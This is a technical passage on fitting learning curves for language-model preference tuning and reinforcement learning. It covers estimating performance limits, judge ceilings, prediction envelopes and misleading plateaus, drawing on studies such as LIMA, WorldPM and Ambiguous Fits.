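Fitting A, B and C_mid together proved difficult, so they used a grid search. They paired each value of A from 0.450 to 0.800, in steps of 0.005, with each of 100 values of C_mid from 100 to 40,000 GPU-hours. They fitted B for each of the 7,100 pairs and kept the pair with the smallest sum of squared errors. They left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours from most fits, because the pass rate rose quickly in that period and less stable runs often departed from the curve.

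The longest run trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. The table shows how the estimated limit depended on the formula and on the part of the run used for fitting.

| Formula | GPU-hours used in the fit | Fitted limit |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 1,500 to 50,000 | 1.0 |
| Power law | 5,000 to 50,000 | 0.74 |
| Logistic | 1,500 to 50,000 | 0.645 |
| Logistic | 5,000 to 50,000 | 0.645 |
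| Logistic | 0 to 100,000 | 0.655 |

The first power-law fit implied that the model would eventually solve every problem, but the pass rate levelled off near 0.65. The comparison with the logistic fit wasn't quite even, because the grid stopped at 0.800 and the logistic fit could never have returned 1.0. This restriction probably made little difference, since the best value was well inside the grid and the curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely predicted the next 50,000.

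The power law did find the right limit when Khatri and colleagues fitted only a late part of the run, such as 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours. This is because the two formulas agree in the tail. When C is much larger than C_mid, the term (C_mid/C)^B is small. For a small number z, 1/(1 + z) is close to 1 − z, so

R(C) ≈ R₀ + (A − R₀)(1 − (C_mid/C)^B) = A − D/C^B

with D = (A − R₀)·C_mid^B. This is a power law with the same limit and the same exponent. The next table uses the values fitted to the long run, B = 1.70 and C_mid ≈ 10,900, to show the share of the total gain that each formula gives.

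| GPU-hours | Logistic curve | Power law with the same A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 10,900 | 50% | 0% |
| 20,000 | 74% | 64% |
| 50,000 | 93.0% | 92.5% |
| 100,000 | 97.7% | 97.7% |

On a logarithmic axis, the fitted logistic curve gets steeper until its midpoint, at about 10,900 GPU-hours, and then flattens, while a power law can only flatten. The power law that best fits both parts is nearly a straight line, which puts its limit far above the data. This probably explains the estimate of 1.0. A power law may fit a preference-tuning curve well if the curve rises steeply from the start, because there is no slow early part to fit.

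### A limit belongs to a training recipe

Khatri and colleagues also found that calculating the model's final layer in 32-bit precision raised the fitted limit from 0.52 to 0.61. They made this change in both the software that generated solutions and the software that updated the model, which reduced small differences in the probabilities the two calculated for the same text. The limit of 0.52 may have been a good forecast for the original recipe, but it was too low an estimate of what the model could learn from the same problems. Precision mattered much less in the researchers' final recipe for this model, which had other safeguards against instability.

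Allowing longer solutions also raised the fitted limit, from 0.610 to 0.645, and a larger model reached 0.710. When the researchers repeated one recipe three times, the limit varied by at most 0.015 in either direction, so chance is unlikely to explain these differences. Ding and colleagues trained a model to imitate worked solutions and then trained it further with reinforcement learning. Using ten times as much compute for the imitation stage raised the fitted limit on mathematics benchmarks from 80.7 to 84.0 points.

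The larger model's limit was 0.710 on held-out problems of the same kind, so faulty problems or answer keys can't explain why the smaller model plateaued at 0.645. The smaller model's curve alone would not have ruled out that explanation.

### A three-point fit that finds the judge's limit

With preference data and an imperfect judge, the measure may well set the limit. In the earlier worked example, a judge with 15% random errors reports win rates of 76.7%, 81.7% and 83.7% at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 times the original amount of data. Three scores at equal multiples of the data determine a power law exactly, without any search. Each tenfold increase multiplies the remaining distance to the limit by 10^(−B), so each gain is the previous gain multiplied by the same factor. Call this factor r. With the unrounded scores,

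r = (0.8374 − 0.8168) / (0.8168 − 0.7666) = 0.0206 / 0.0502 = 0.41

The later gains are 0.0206 × r, then 0.0206 × r², and so on. Adding all of them to the last score gives

A = 0.8374 + 0.0206 × r/(1 − r) = 0.852

The estimated limit is about 85.2%, with B = 0.39. The fit looks excellent because the curve passes through all three scores and predicts 84.6% at 100,000 times the original data, where the judge's average score would be 84.5%. A developer might conclude that the policy has almost converged, since the estimated limit leaves at most 1.5 points to gain from more data.

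In fact, the policy's latent quality keeps rising by 1 logit with every tenfold increase in data. The fit has recovered the judge's ceiling of 85%, which is a limit of the measure. A better formula wouldn't have helped, because the reported win rate in this example is exactly a logistic curve in the logarithm of the amount of data, with R₀ = 0.15, A = 0.85 and B = 0.43. A perfect logistic fit would return the same ceiling, and we would learn no more about the policy from it.

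An exponential can also pass through the same three scores, with a limit of 83.7%, which would mean no gain remains. Mohr and van Rijn define the saturation point as the amount of data beyond which the score stays within a small chosen distance of its limit. If that distance is one point, the saturation point is about 1,500 times the original data for the exponential and about 25,000 times for the power law. The best logarithmic fit misses the middle score by a point and forecasts 87.8% at 100,000 times the data, which is more than the judge can report on average. Measuring the win rate at that data size on 500 prompts, with a standard error of 1.6 points, would count against the logarithmic forecast but couldn't distinguish the exponential from the power law.

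If evaluators know the judge's error rate, they can check whether its errors explain a fitted limit. Correcting the limit of 0.852 for those errors, as before, gives a true win rate just above 100%, which is impossible and suggests that the limit is the judge's ceiling. A fitted limit of 80% would convert to a true win rate of 93%, or about 2.6 logits, so random judging errors alone would not explain why the curve stopped there.

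Evaluators can also fit the curve to estimates of latent quality, which they build from direct comparisons between successive checkpoints and correct for the judge's errors. In the example, these estimates would average 2, 3 and 4 logits at the same three data sizes. The two gains are equal, so r = 1 and the formula for A divides by zero. The power law then gives no finite limit, and logarithmic growth fits exactly.

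## Deciding how far to trust a fitted limit

A curve can fit every score closely and still have the wrong limit, because power laws with very different limits can look almost identical over the range tested.

Suppose a policy's accuracy on a benchmark follows a power law with a limit of 70%. It scores 50% after training on 2,000 preference pairs, and each doubling of the data closes about 19% of the remaining distance to the limit (B = 0.3). Evaluators test it at seven training-set sizes, from 2,000 pairs to 128,000. The last column of the table shows a second power law fitted to the same seven scores, with B fixed at 0.15. This curve approaches its limit of 81% more slowly.

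| Preference pairs | True curve (B = 0.3) | Rival fit (B = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 50.0% | 50.6% |
| 16,000 | 59.3% | 58.8% |
| 128,000 | 64.3% | 64.8% |
| 1.28 million | 67.1% | 69.6% |
| Limit | 70.0% | 81.2% |

The two curves differ by at most 0.6 points at the sizes tested. With 500 prompts, each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, which is too large to tell the curves apart. Distinguishing them reliably would take around 16,000 prompts at every size.

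The two curves differ even more in how much data a given score requires, because on a nearly flat curve a small difference in height corresponds to a large difference in data. The true curve reaches 69% at 43 million pairs and the rival reaches it at 900,000, a 48-fold difference.

### Measuring the ambiguity

In *Ambiguous Fits* (October 2026), Mlodozeniec and Frei measured how large such differences can get. They studied pretraining loss, a model's error in predicting text, so their curves fall towards a minimum instead of rising towards a maximum.

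The researchers first made up ten losses for training runs between 10^17 and 10^21 operations, with 2% noise. They fitted two power laws whose total misfit to the data differed by less than 0.12%, and both were within 1% of the best possible fit. Yet at 300 times the scale of the largest run, the two curves differed 74.6-fold in the compute needed to reach the same pretraining loss. Across all fits within 1% of the best, the predicted loss at that scale ranged from 0.12 to 0.24. The researchers designed these data to be ambiguous by joining two power laws with different exponents, so the result shows that such disagreement is possible, but not how common it is.

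Their second test used four published datasets with 81 to 149 training runs each, including those behind DeepMind's Chinchilla and Meta's Llama 3 scaling studies. They fitted the usual five-parameter formula by the usual method, starting a local search from each of 3,125 grid points and keeping the best result. They then looked for other fits that matched the data at least as well. At 300 times the largest run, the compute forecasts from these fits differed 14-fold in the least ambiguous dataset and 146-fold in the most ambiguous.

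Some of that range comes from poor optimisation. The standard fits had losses 2% to 180% above the minimum, and fewer alternatives would have matched a better fit. But the search for alternatives was incomplete, so the true ranges could be wider. Most preference-tuning projects don't need to forecast as far as 300 times the data, but they also tend to have far fewer than 81 training runs.

### Prediction envelopes

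Evaluators can report a prediction envelope instead of a single forecast. The envelope is the range of forecasts from all the fits that match the data about as well as the best one.

Mlodozeniec and Frei give a method that is guaranteed not to miss any acceptable fit. It divides the possible parameter values into boxes. They rewrote the power law so that raising any parameter raises every prediction within the range of the data, so two opposite corners of a box give the lowest and highest predictions in that box. If even the closest prediction in a box misses too many scores by too much, the algorithm discards the box. Otherwise it splits the box and tries again, starting with the boxes that allow the most extreme forecasts. For a three-parameter power law, finding each end of the envelope took less than a minute. For the five-parameter formula, the search exceeded their computing budget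 at the tolerances needed.

A preference-tuning curve usually has only three parameters, and the grid search over B described earlier gives nearly the same answer. Evaluators keep every acceptable value of B, not just the best, and for each one record the highest and lowest forecasts that acceptable values of A and D allow.

They also have to decide which fits are acceptable. The 1% in *Ambiguous Fits* is a numerical tolerance, not a confidence level, and the analysis doesn't account for chance differences between training runs. When the standard errors are known, a common rule is to accept any fit whose weighted sum of squared errors is within 3.84 of the minimum. This gives an approximate 95% interval for any one forecast. The next table applies this rule to the example, assuming the measured scores happen to fall exactly on the true curve.

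| Prompts at each size | Forecast for 1.28 million pairs | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 61% to 78% | 61% to no limit |
| 16,000 | 66% to 69% | 67% to 76% |

With 500 prompts, the evaluators can't rule out either that the policy has already converged or that its score will keep growing logarithmically. Ruling out logarithmic growth would take about 1,900 prompts at each size. With 16,000 prompts, the forecast for ten times the data is precise enough to be useful, but the range for the limit is still three times as wide as the forecast's.

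This envelope covers only power laws, so evaluators should repeat the calculation for every formula that predicts held-out runs well and report the widest range. It also includes only the noise that went into the standard errors, which should cover the variation between training runs as well as between prompts. Even in a careful study, a fitting error can make the uncertainty look too small. Mlodozeniec and Frei cite a 2024 reanalysis of the Chinchilla data, which found that the original confidence intervals were implausibly narrow because the optimiser had stopped too early.

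A report of an envelope should state the data sizes, the number of runs and prompts at each size, the formulas tried, the fitting method and the rule for accepting a fit. It should give both the limit and the forecast for a specific amount of data. Publishing the scores is even better, since others can then calculate their own envelope, but most studies don't publish them. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling. Of these, 45 gave a numerical scaling law, but only 28 described how they fitted it and 17 provided scores or model checkpoints.

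### Runs too short to have a measurable limit

Sometimes the right decision is not to estimate a limit. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (July 2026) used chess to study how pretraining affects later reinforcement learning. The researchers pretrained small language models on human games, then trained them on chess puzzles with a reward only if every move was correct. Their 36 reinforcement-learning runs used models with 20 million, 50 million, 200 million and 680 million parameters.

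Only the runs with the smallest model lasted long enough to start levelling off. The researchers fitted logistic curves to these ten runs and estimated limits between 12% and 47% of puzzles solved. For the larger models, estimating limits would have taken roughly ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute per run, so the researchers estimated only the score at a fixed amount of compute and how fast it was rising.

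The ten limits also varied linearly with the model's pretraining loss, which explained 90% of the variation. Better-pretrained models reached higher limits. Each limit was therefore specific to its starting checkpoint, even though the model size and the puzzles were the same throughout.

The study's formula for the slope of a logistic curve explains why a short run is hard to interpret. If s is the share of the total gain that training has already achieved, then the slope on a logarithmic axis is proportional to

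s × (1 − s)

The slope of a logistic curve is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of the total gain reached so far. This product is 0.25 at the midpoint and 0.09 at both 10% and 90% of the gain, so a curve that rises slowly could be near its beginning or its end. Someone who sees only a short, flat stretch needs other evidence to tell which, such as how the score compares with a stronger model's on the same test.

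The choice of test puzzles also affected the measured slope. On the easiest puzzles, the larger models already scored close to the maximum, so they seemed to gain little from more training. The researchers avoided this by using puzzles of intermediate difficulty for their main analysis. A program can check the answers to chess puzzles, so the shape of these curves may not carry over to preference tuning, but the problem of short runs also applies there.

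### Growth with no limit

The curve may have no limit. In the theoretical result from Aouad and colleagues, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. Whenever the budget doesn't bind, the gain grows roughly as √log M, which has no upper limit.

In their model, every possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A share p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. Someone chooses M pairs in advance, without knowing the rewards, and collects a label for each. The starting policy knows nothing about the rewards. The trained policy can use the labels in any way at all, provided that its average divergence from the starting policy is at most K. Its average gain in true reward then satisfies

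gain ≤ σ √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The proof has two halves. The first concerns the budget. A standard inequality bounds how much an average can change between two distributions, given the divergence between them. Applied to t times the reward, for any positive number t, it gives

t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2

where the last term comes from the bell curve. Dividing by t gives gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

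The amount of data sets a second bound. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the labels contain no information about any others. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses are relevant to the prompt, so even a policy that always found the best of them could gain no more than the highest of about 2pM draws from the bell curve. The same calculation, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, gives a bound of σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Both bounds hold, so the smaller one applies.

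Growth is slow because the best draw improves slowly as the number of draws increases. The best of 100 draws from a bell curve averages 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 averages 3.9.

Aouad and colleagues also constructed a method that comes close to the bound. It takes about √(2M) responses, compares every pair and picks the best relevant one that the budget allows. When M and K are large, its gain is within a factor of about 1.4 of the maximum. Noisy labels don't change the form of the result, although it may require more comparisons before it holds.

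Once log(1 + 2pM) exceeds K, the bound no longer rises with data. The earlier example, which used the rough form, put this point at about 22,000 comparisons for K = 10. With p included, it is 11,000 if every response is relevant to every prompt, and 1.1 million if 1% are. Nobody can look up p for a real dataset, because it is a simplified stand-in for how well labels on one prompt help with another. The model also treats rewards as independent, so a label on one response gives no information about a similar one. Real reward models learn features that many responses share.

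### A test with 300,000 comparisons

In the experiment mentioned earlier, Aouad and colleagues treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true rewards. A 4-billion-parameter language model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot site. The researchers paired the responses to each prompt into 300 comparisons, and the reward model labelled every comparison.

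They then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The number of comparisons ranged from 600 (two prompts) to 300,000 (all 1,000), always with 300 per prompt, so the curve shows the effect of adding new prompts, not of adding more pairs on old ones. For testing, the language model wrote 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and each proxy picked the one it scored highest out of N. The researchers tried many values of N and recorded the highest average true reward. Choosing N this way requires knowing the true rewards, so in practice the gain would be somewhat lower.

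For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, the researchers fitted four formulas to results at ten dataset sizes. The share of variation explained (R²) was 0.992 for the square root of log M, 0.990 for log M, 0.803 for the square root of M, and 0.571 for M itself. The last two clearly fail, and a significance test found no significant difference between the first two. When the researchers added random errors that changed 33.6% of the labels, log M fitted slightly better than its square root for this proxy (0.954 against 0.951). The evidence for the square root of log M comes from the larger proxies with noise-free labels. When the researchers reweighted the sampled responses by the 4-billion-parameter proxy's scores, instead of picking the best one, R² was 0.970 for the square root of log M and 0.963 for log M, a statistically significant difference.

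The fitted curve looks flat long before it stops rising. Doubling the data from 300,000 to 600,000 comparisons would add about 9% of the gain made between 600 and 300,000, and a tenfold increase to 3 million would add 30%.

However, none of the four formulas has a limit, so comparing them can't show that a limit is absent. A power law with B = 0.055 does have a limit, at about 3.5 times the gain measured so far. From 600 to 300,000 comparisons, it differs from the square-root-of-log curve by at most 0.2% of the measured gain, which is too little for any realistic experiment over that range to detect.

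For the decision that a developer actually faces, this matters less than it might seem:

| Formula | Limit, relative to the gain so far | Extra gain from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| a + b√log M | None | 30% |
| a + b log M | None | 37% |
| Power law, B = 0.055 | 3.5 times | 29% |

The experiment also shows that the rough form of the theory can't be used to locate the point where the KL budget starts to limit the gains. Picking the best of 8,192 responses gives a KL divergence of at most 8.0. If the gains followed √min(log M, K) exactly, they would stop growing once log M passed 8, at about 3,000 comparisons, but they kept growing up to 300,000.

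The researchers reweighted the sampled responses to approximate the ideal result of KL-penalised training, rather than training a policy. This gave the same pattern, but actual training may fall short of that ideal. Human labels might also give a different curve, since people disagree in ways that random label errors don't reproduce.

### Plateaus that end and curves that fall

Real learning curves sometimes fall, and sometimes speed up again after slowing down past the midpoint. All the formulas so far assume that neither happens.

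Researchers have studied temporary plateaus in learning since 1899, when Bryan and Harter measured how people learned telegraphic code. According to *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, learners' speed stopped improving for a while as they moved from recognising letters to recognising words, and again as they moved from words to phrases. A curve fitted during either plateau would have put the limit too low. The late drop in training loss during the WorldPM runs may be a parallel in preference modelling.

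In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) measured how often learning curves are ill-behaved in ordinary machine learning. They trained more than 20 standard classifiers on 72 datasets, increasing the training data by about 9% at a time and repeating each measurement 25 times. They counted a curve as ill-behaved only if its departure from the expected shape was statistically significant.

| Behaviour | Share of curves |
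|---|---|
| Got worse with more data at some point | 11.1% |
| Returns to extra data did not steadily diminish | 10.3% |
| Either of these | 14.3% |
| Was worse at the largest size than at an earlier one (dipping) | 7.1% |
| Got worse and then recovered (peaking) | 4.4% |

The significance level was 5%, so chance alone could account for the 4.4% with a peak. The other figures are harder to attribute to chance. Some of the dips might have turned into peaks with more data.

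The share of ill-behaved curves depended heavily on the learning method. It was 1.5% for decision trees and 27.9% for multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network. Some of the perceptrons' peaks arose because batch size interacted with training set size. Standardising the input data, so that every feature had the same mean and spread, removed most of the perceptrons' problems, but rescaling the data to a fixed range didn't always help.

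These were small classifiers trained on tabular data, so the percentages don't apply to language models. The study is more useful as a warning about how few points most curves have. An earlier database had a quarter as many training-set sizes per curve, and Yan and colleagues found misbehaviour in only 8.1% of its curves, though the datasets also differed. Doubling the data at each step, which is sensible when training runs are expensive, gives even fewer points and would miss most short dips.

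Curves that get worse at some point are also much harder to fit. The typical squared error of a power law was more than ten times as large for these curves as for others. If the last few scores fall in a dip, the fitted limit will be too low. A drop too large to be explained by the score's standard error is a reason to repeat that run before fitting anything.

### Plateaus created by averaging

A benchmark score is an average over many kinds of prompt, and it can flatten while learning continues. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* notes that averaging over different learners or different skills can create a plateau, and its simplest model illustrates this.

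In that model, a learner meets situations one at a time and masters each at the first encounter. The score is the probability that it has already mastered the next situation. Suppose half of all requests are spread evenly over 10 common types and the other half evenly over 10,000 rare types.

| Examples seen | Common types mastered | Rare types mastered | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 0.05% | 20% |
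| 100 | 99% | 0.5% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 5% | 52% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 39% | 70% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 99% | 99.7% |

Between 100 and 1,000 examples the average rises by only 2 points, and a curve fitted to the first three rows would level off just above 50%. But the learner masters new rare types at a nearly constant rate over that range, and there are too many of them for this to raise the average much. More data of the same kind eventually takes the score to nearly 100%.

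Averaging over training runs can also produce a misleading plateau. Suppose four runs each improve suddenly, two at 20,000 preference pairs and two at 80,000. Their average is flat between those sizes, at a level that none of the runs stayed at.

The remedy is to plot each skill and each run separately before averaging. The separate scores are noisier, though. If 500 prompts are divided among ten skills, each skill gets 50, and a score near 50% then has a standard error of 7 points. Splitting the prompts into only two or three groups, by how common or how hard the task is, gives less noisy scores.

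The same source argues that the shape of a learning curve mainly reflects how often different situations occur, and that several mechanisms produce curves of the same shape. In the simple model, the curve is exponential if all situations are equally common and follows a power law if their frequencies do. A good fit with either formula is therefore poor evidence about what is happening inside the policy.

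### How far a claim can reach

Li and colleagues found no consensus on how far beyond the data a scaling law remains accurate. A reasonable rule is to extrapolate by no larger a factor than has already worked in a held-out test. If a curve fitted to runs of up to 16,000 pairs correctly predicted the score at 128,000, eight times as many, that supports a forecast from 128,000 to about a million. The test counts only if the formula also predicted the score better than assuming no change.

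| What the evaluators have | What they can claim |
|---|---|
| Two or more scores with no significant difference | No detectable gain over this range, and the largest gain that the noise could hide |
| A formula that passed a held-out test k times beyond the fitted data | A range of scores for up to k times the largest run |
| A narrow range for the limit under every formula that passed, and a failed forecast from logarithmic growth | A limit for this training recipe, kind of data and measure |
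| No fit that passed | Only the scores themselves |

The claims in the second and third rows also require separate curves for the main skills and runs, in case averaging created the plateau. The rule can still fail when a plateau is temporary, because no test on the existing data can rule out a change that begins beyond the range of that data.

Suppose the evaluators in the example at the start of this section used 16,000 prompts at each size and the power law passed the eightfold test. They could then forecast a score of about 66% to 69% at a million pairs, but they could not claim that the policy will converge at 70%, even though in this case it will.

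## Scoring the same models on several measures

A fitted limit applies only to one measure, and the policy may still be improving in ways that measure misses. The most direct way to find out is to take the saved checkpoints from the flat stretch and score them again with another benchmark, another judge or another way of counting successes. Because the checkpoints are the same, if the new curve rises where the old one was flat, the old measure missed a change in behaviour.

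A stricter version of this comparison scores the same responses with both measures. Two benchmarks usually have different prompts, and a policy can improve on one set but not the other. If both measures score identical responses, different prompts can't explain a disagreement.

### The LIMA plateau

An influential early plateau comes from *LIMA* (2023), by Zhou, Liu and colleagues. They trained a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model to imitate 1,000 carefully chosen responses, without any preference data. On 300 prompts, people preferred LIMA's response to GPT-4's, or saw no significant difference, 43% of the time. The researchers took this as strong support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment mostly teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small number of examples should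 be enough to align a model.

To test whether more examples helped, they also trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 questions and answers from the Stack Exchange forums. Each version wrote five responses to every test prompt, and GPT-3.5 graded their helpfulness from 1 to 6. The average grade was 3.83 with 2,000 examples and stayed roughly flat up to 32,000.

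The grades were well below the maximum, and some changes in the data affected them. Training on 2,000 unfiltered Stack Exchange answers gave an average of 3.33, and training on 2,000 articles from the how-to site wikiHow gave 3.49. If grades vary by about one point between prompts, a gain of 0.2 from extra data would probably have been detectable. Zhou and colleagues concluded that varied prompts and good responses matter more than quantity.

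However, the grades may mainly reflect presentation. The grader's instructions reserve the top grade for responses organised with headings, bullet points or numbered lists, and none of the six grade descriptions includes correctness, so a model that learned to make fewer mistakes could have kept the same grade. The filter that raised the average by half a point was also partly stylistic, since it removed short answers, very long ones and those in the first person.

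Other measures in the paper behaved differently. As the 65-billion-parameter model trained, the grades GPT-3.5 gave it improved, but its perplexity on held-out Stack Exchange answers got worse. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so a developer who relied on it would have stopped training too early. LIMA also did much worse in conversations than on single prompts. In ten live conversations, 45% of its replies were excellent and 15 of 42 failed. After the researchers added 30 example dialogues to the training set, 76% were excellent and 1 of 46 failed. The flat curve covered single responses, so it did not show how much the model could still improve in conversation.

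A forum post, *MetaAI*, objected that the paper relied on preference judgements and included no standard benchmarks. One commenter replied that human judgements are usually better than benchmarks, which can have badly designed questions or leak into the training data.

### Formatting levels off before reasoning

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) supplied some of the missing benchmark results in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They trained Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following or multi-step questions. Benchmark scores kept rising over the range tested, roughly as a power of the number of examples. The fitted formula has no upper limit, so it must eventually fail for scores that can't exceed 100%.

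The researchers then had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers on the mathematics and multi-step questions by type of error. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training sets (7,500 examples for mathematics and 2,700 for multi-step questions). Both counts come from the same responses, so different prompts can't explain the difference. Someone who measured only formatting would have concluded that training was finished after about 100 examples.

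They also compared two versions of Llama 3 8B, one trained on 1,000 examples from the LIMA dataset and the other on 1,000 examples of the task itself. GPT-4o chose between the two models' responses using LIMA's judging instructions, and the researchers measured accuracy separately.

| | Accuracy, LIMA-trained | Accuracy, task-trained | Judge prefers LIMA-trained | Judge prefers task-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
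| Mathematics | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Multi-step questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

On mathematics, the judge preferred the LIMA-trained model's answer on 84.4% of problems, although the task-trained model's accuracy was 31.8 points higher. The task-trained model must therefore have been the only one to answer correctly on at least 31.8% of problems. Even if these included all 15.6% of problems on which the LIMA-trained model was not preferred, the judge still chose a wrong answer over a right one on at least 16% of all problems.

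Raghavendra and colleagues attribute this to the LIMA-trained model's chatbot-style answers. The task-trained model had learned a terse format of sub-questions, calculations and a final number. On the multi-step questions, though, the judge favoured the model with the higher accuracy score. A judge can fail badly on one task and be adequate on another, so evaluators need to check it on each task.

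These results count against the idea that performance always saturates after a few examples, but not necessarily against the superficial alignment hypothesis. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score. In their version of the hypothesis, a short program with access to a pretrained model is enough to perform well on many difficult tasks. They found that programs of about 151 kilobytes, including any training data or adjusted weights, could adapt a model to perform strongly on some tasks. Getting the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained typically took megabytes to gigabytes. A model can therefore be easy to adapt and still have a lot to gain from further training.

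The LIMA experiments and those by Raghavendra and colleagues used supervised examples, where the model imitates a given response, instead of preference pairs. The evidence on preference pairs is more limited but supports the same conclusion. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models, found that performance under DPO rose to an optimum and then fell, and that the optimum depended on the task. The developers therefore tuned the size of the preference dataset along with the learning rate, and chose 150,000 to 260,000 pairs, depending on the model.

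### Fifteen million forum preferences

The largest comparison of this kind with preference data is WorldPM. Wang and colleagues took pairs of answers to the same Stack Exchange question and labelled the one with more net votes as better. They trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million such pairs, using each pair only once. During training, they measured the Bradley–Terry loss on three kinds of test set.

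| Kind of test | What the reward model must do | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Reject well-written responses that contain errors or miss the point | Loss falls | Loss falls | Loss falls |
| Objective | Pick the correct answer in mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following | No success on any test | Falls slightly on some tests, rises on harder ones | Loss falls on all tests |
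| Subjective | Match the preferences of public voters, trained annotators or GPT-4 | No improvement | No improvement | No improvement |

With only the subjective tests, evaluators would have concluded that the 72-billion-parameter model stopped learning early, but the other two kinds of test show that it was still getting better at detecting errors. The objective tests would have been equally misleading for the smallest model, because it made no progress on them while it improved on the adversarial ones.

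Loss can also mislead because it depends on a reward model's confidence as well as on which response it prefers. Suppose a model ranks 80% of pairs correctly and always scores its preferred response 2 points higher. Its average loss is 0.53. If the gap grows to 4 points and the rankings stay the same, the loss rises to 0.82. Growing confidence could therefore hide an improvement in ranking. This isn't the whole explanation here, though. When Wang and colleagues rescaled the rewards in their style analysis to fit the test labels as well as possible, the subjective loss still didn't improve with more data.

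### Two benchmarks that peak at different points

Results for the same reward models also varied by measure in the test mentioned earlier, where they chose among 256 responses from a fixed policy. With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, scores on AlpacaEval, where a model judge compares responses, peaked at 0.6 million pairs. Scores on Arena-Hard kept improving until 10 million pairs, about 17 times as many. That reward model's direct scores on the subjective tests levelled off at around 3 million pairs.

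Wang and colleagues trace the difference to the judges' instructions. Arena-Hard's judge has to write its own answer first, then consider whether each response is helpful, relevant and concise. AlpacaEval's judge gets only a short explanation before choosing the best output from a human perspective. With more training, the reward models chose shorter responses, which fit Arena-Hard's instructions but lowered their AlpacaEval scores, where raw scores closely followed length. When the researchers controlled for length, AlpacaEval also showed a clear advantage for the 72-billion-parameter model over the 7-billion one, which had been hard to see in the raw scores.

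The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the two benchmarks also use different prompts. Judging the same responses with both sets of instructions would isolate the effect of the instructions.

Wang and colleagues also compared two finished policies. They fine-tuned two 72-billion-parameter reward models on the same preference data, but only one had first trained on the forum pairs. They then used each reward model in reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter model. The in-house tests in the table follow Arena-Hard's method, so their scores behave like win rates. The last column, calculated from the scores, gives each gain in logits to correct for the compression of win rates near 100%.

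| Test | Without forum training | With forum training | Gain in points | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (in-house) | 56.6 | 64.5 | 7.9 | 0.33 |
| Instruction following (in-house) | 61.2 | 66.2 | 5.0 | 0.22 |
| Creative writing (in-house) | 73.5 | 78.1 | 4.6 | 0.25 |
| Mathematics (in-house) | 60.1 | 62.4 | 2.3 | 0.10 |
| Open questions (in-house) | 70.3 | 71.4 | 1.1 | 0.05 |
| Arena-Hard | 91.1 | 93.1 | 2.1 | 0.29 |
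| AlpacaEval | 90.9 | 91.0 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

The gain on Arena-Hard is about a quarter of the gain on coding in points, but the two are almost equal in logits, so most of the difference in points comes from Arena-Hard's ceiling. A ceiling does not explain the result on AlpacaEval, where the gain is close to zero in either unit. AlpacaEval's judge may have failed to detect the improvement, or the policy may not have improved on AlpacaEval's prompts. The results cover one policy of each kind, so chance differences between training runs could also account for some of the smaller gains.

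### How much of the flat curve is style?

Wang and colleagues checked whether style was hiding an improvement on the subjective tests by using the kind of style control described earlier, with the difference in reward as an extra term. The adjustment had a large effect when the labels came from public voters or GPT-4, and the effect grew with more training and larger models. It hardly changed the results for the trained annotators, who had followed detailed guidelines.

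The researchers also measured how much the reward models relied on style, using the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables. In a balanced set of pairs, a reward model that picks the longer response 50% of the time has a phi of 0 for length, and one that does so 70% of the time has a phi of 0.4. The models' predictions correlated with length more strongly than the forum votes did, but this correlation tended to fall during training as the models relied less on a shortcut they had learned early on.

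Splitting the held-out forum pairs by length shows how this happened. When the better answer was longer, accuracy reached 82% very early in training and then stayed about the same. When the better answer was shorter, accuracy started at 57% and rose with the logarithm of the amount of data. An evaluator who tested only pairs of the first kind would have seen a plateau almost from the start. Even a mixed test understates the progress on pairs of the second kind. If the better answer is longer in 60% of pairs, a 10-point rise on the others adds only 4 points to overall accuracy.

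**Style does not fully explain the plateau.** After the adjustment for style, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one on the public and expert labels, but more training data still brought no improvement on the subjective tests. The trained annotators' labels are especially informative because style had little effect on them and their curve was still flat. Wang and colleagues leave the cause open, but suspect that forum users' preferences conflict with those of the test annotators in ways that length and formatting don't capture.

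The subjective tests had room for higher scores. On the public votes, a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on 800,000 forum pairs was right 62.8% of the time, while one of the same size trained on about 800,000 pairs from a public preference dataset was right 65.5% of the time. The forum data may therefore have run out of useful information about what these voters wanted. That would be behavioural saturation for this kind of data, although other data could still help.

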